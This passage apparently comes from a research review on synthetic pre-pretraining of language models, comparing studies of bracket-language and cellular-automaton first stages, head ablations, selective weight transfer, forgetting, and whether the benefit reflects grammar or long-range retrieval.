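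Stern and colleagues also question the usual comparison with natural text. In the control, researchers often replace the synthetic tokens with extra English, then reset the optimiser and learning-rate schedule before the main training, as they do after a synthetic first stage. In Stern and colleagues' runs, this reset made the English control worse. That could have contributed to Lee and colleagues' most surprising result, that 164 million automaton tokens were a better first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of English. Stern and colleagues also cite Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), who tried to reproduce the 33% saving from brackets. They recovered the gain under the original conditions but did not find it consistently with other model sizes, tokenizers and languages. The saving corresponds to an improvement in loss of only about 0.6%. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small lead is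 equivalent to many tokens, and a slightly better baseline can remove it.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (September 2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, give the best evidence on the other side. They trained models with 500 million, one billion and three billion parameters on four mixtures of text, for 21 billion tokens each. Starting with 500 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 percentage points in nine of the twelve combinations of model size and mixture. The mean gains at the three sizes were 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points. Two models with three billion parameters kept their advantage up to 100 billion tokens. One scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while its counterpart without the Dyck steps scored 62.0 after 84 billion. With seven billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points.

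Most of these figures come from single runs, but the gain was positive at all 14 points measured in the longer runs, so it is unlikely to be noise. A weak baseline is harder to rule out, because Yamaguchi and colleagues used only one initialization scheme and reset the optimizer in their English control. They also measured benchmark scores, whereas Stern and colleagues draw their main conclusions from the loss. This difference doesn't fully explain why the results disagree, since Stern and colleagues' benchmark scores mostly didn't improve either. Repeating the runs at three billion parameters with a few different initializations would probably settle more than increasing the scale again.

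### Bracket heads after language training

Even if the bracket stage doesn't make training more efficient, a mechanism learned in it could survive training on English. Hu and colleagues tested this by ablation. After the bracket stage, they pruned attention heads step by step, keeping the loss on brackets as low as possible, until half of the heads were left. They then trained the complete network on English. Finally, they replaced the outputs of the heads that pruning had removed with their averages.

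The English-trained network performed much better with only the bracket heads than with random selections of the same size, and also better than with only the other half. This held for both loss and BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". The complete network did better still, so English also depended on other heads.

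Hu and colleagues chose the heads before the network had seen any English, so the choice can't have been based on their usefulness for English. The test shows that the same heads still matter after training on English, but their computation may have changed. They may matter only because they were already well organised when that training began, which made them the easiest to adapt. Pruning may also favour certain layers, and heads in those layers might matter for any task. One could check for this layer effect by choosing the heads, resetting all heads to random values, training on English, and seeing whether the chosen positions still outperform randomly selected ones.

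### Keeping some weights and resetting the rest

In selective transfer, the researcher intervenes earlier. After the first stage, they keep one part of the network, such as the attention weights, reset the rest to random values, and train the whole network on the second task. If the advantage remains, the kept part was enough to produce it. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to transformers with two layers and four heads per layer.

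One of their second tasks was retrieval. The network reads 30 marker-value pairs, then one of the markers again, and has to output that marker's value. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over ten runs, taken from the longer account by Jiang and colleagues. A network without a first stage scored 11.3%.

| First stage | Everything kept | Only attention kept | Only MLPs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
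| Copying a list | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Simulating a stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Interleaved brackets, 16 types | 18.6 | 16.5 | 8.9 |

In the first three rows, the attention weights contained almost everything the network needed, and the MLPs from the first stage interfered. After pretraining on nested brackets, neither the attention weights nor the MLPs were enough alone, so that mechanism must depend on several parts of the network together. Transferring only one part at a time would miss it.

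Jiang and colleagues also combined parts from different first stages, taking attention weights from a model pretrained to remove duplicates and MLPs from one pretrained on a simple cellular automaton. The combined network averaged 89.3% across retrieval, two kinds of addition and sorting, compared with 80.6% with the attention weights alone and 57.4% from a random start.

On addition with reversed digits, keeping the pretrained MLPs or the whole pretrained network worked better than keeping only the pretrained attention. After pretraining on the automaton, the whole network reached 91.0%. The evidence for the MLPs is weak, however, because they reached only 70.5% on their own, below the 76.4% from random initialization, and the results varied widely between runs.

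Natural language is the most important exception here. When Jiang and colleagues moved to English text, keeping only the MLPs worked better than keeping only attention or keeping everything. With only the MLPs kept, the model reached its usual loss on web text with 42% of the text instead of 55%. Attention mattered more for code without comments. Keeping both was best for code with comments and for math word problems.

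Lee and colleagues found the opposite on web text. After the automaton stage, resetting the attention weights did the most damage, and keeping the MLPs and the normalisation weights made the result worse. On code, the MLPs made almost no difference. Both groups tested English, so the kind of second task can't explain the contradiction, but their first stages were very different. Inferring a new rule for every sequence may put more of the useful structure into attention than removing duplicates or merging lists does. A forecast of which weights will carry a benefit therefore has to account for both corpora.

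Lee and colleagues examined what the attention weights had learned by counting prefix-matching heads, which attend from the second A in "A B ... A" back to B and so help the network predict B again. They fed the model random sequences twice in a row and measured how much more attention each head paid to the right position than when the second half was new. They counted a head if its score exceeded that of 99% of the heads in untrained networks. The automaton-trained models had 22 times as many of these heads as untrained ones, which suggests that roughly a fifth of all their heads met the threshold.

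This shows that the first stage builds a mechanism that could be useful for language, but not that the mechanism survives language training. The test used automaton tokens, whose embeddings are removed before that training begins. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare the models with ones trained only on text, which can develop such heads too. They did find that, after language training, models without a first stage attended to distant tokens in early layers and to nearby ones in later layers, while models that had started with automata did the reverse. The first stage therefore had a lasting effect, but this comparison doesn't show whether it helped.

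Some of the gain in language modelling seems to come from a better scale of weights rather than from a mechanism. Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The networks lost most of their advantage on retrieval and addition but kept part of it in language modelling. This is in line with Stern and colleagues' results on initialization.

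### Whether the first stage is forgotten

Stern and colleagues argue that networks progressively lose what they learn in the first stage. They gave a network a vocabulary that covered both English and the synthetic data, so they could keep measuring its loss on brackets, automata or code during language training. This loss fell in the first stage and began to rise as soon as English replaced the synthetic data. When they spread the same amount of synthetic data evenly throughout training, the network kept improving on it. Its loss on English was also slightly lower than with a separate first stage, though the difference was not significant for every corpus.

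Luo and colleagues' deleted rules showed that a rising loss on old data is weak evidence that a mechanism has gone. A network that now gives brackets a low probability will predict them badly even if it can still match them. Stern and colleagues anticipate this objection and note that the loss also rose on code, although many of its words and symbols keep appearing in English. But a network can keep predicting those words in English sentences while giving a lower probability to the order that code requires.

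Their result therefore doesn't refute Hu and colleagues' ablation, which measured how much the model's English depended on the bracket heads. Fine-tuning the model on brackets again, with a model that had learned only English as the control, would test both accounts more directly. Activation patching could then show whether the model uses whatever survived from the bracket training when it processes English sentences.

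### Grammar or retrieval

Hu and colleagues give two reasons to think the surviving mechanism is grammatical. Starting with a formal language improved BLiMP scores, while extra English did not. And when they cut the network down to its bracket heads, it lost more accuracy on word forms than on syntax and meaning, so those heads seem to deal mainly with sentence structure.

All four formal languages raised the BLiMP score, even the language of repeated strings, which has no hierarchy and increased the loss on English. Jiang and colleagues also raised the BLiMP score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 73.2% to 75.5% by first training it to merge lists. If tasks without any grammatical structure can improve the score, an improvement after training on brackets is not good evidence that the network transferred knowledge of structure.

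At larger scales, even the improvement in grammar became unreliable. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' main experiments, k-Shuffle Dyck raised BLiMP scores in nine of the twelve combinations of model size and text, but only one of these gains was larger than its variation between checkpoints, compared with ten gains in the benchmark average. At three billion parameters, cellular automata, which have no nested structure, raised the benchmark average by almost the same amount as k-Shuffle Dyck and raised BLiMP scores slightly more. BLiMP scores were noisy in the longer runs, however. In one run, the difference from the baseline went from +3.1 points after 42 billion tokens to −15.5 after 100 billion. These results rule out a large, dependable benefit for grammar, but not a small one.

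Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the first stage teaches long-range retrieval instead. They tested models on passages that repeat a list of nouns, so a model can predict the second list by looking back at the first. Training on brackets first improved scores on this test in all twelve combinations, and in seven of them the improvement was larger than its variation between checkpoints. The benchmarks with the most consistent gains also require information from earlier in a passage. This is a correlation across tests, and they did not intervene on the network, but it is consistent with the prefix-matching heads that Lee and colleagues found.

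It fits the first-stage tasks less well. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that brackets and automata require a network to find a specific earlier position, while removing duplicates only requires a record of which symbols have appeared. That would explain why a first stage of removing duplicates lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. But a network can predict interleaved brackets by counting, without finding any particular one, and it has to keep track of its place in the original list to write it out without duplicates. In the small transformers, interleaved brackets barely helped with retrieval, while the attention weights learned from removing duplicates raised retrieval to 88.9%.

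The amount of training may explain the failure better. Jiang and colleagues improved language models by training them on a few million tokens of a task that required removing duplicates, but the benefit shrank when a network had learned the task too well. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained for 500 steps, or about a billion tokens, and kept all the resulting weights. If overtrained MLPs caused the damage, resetting them and keeping only the attention weights should remove most of it.
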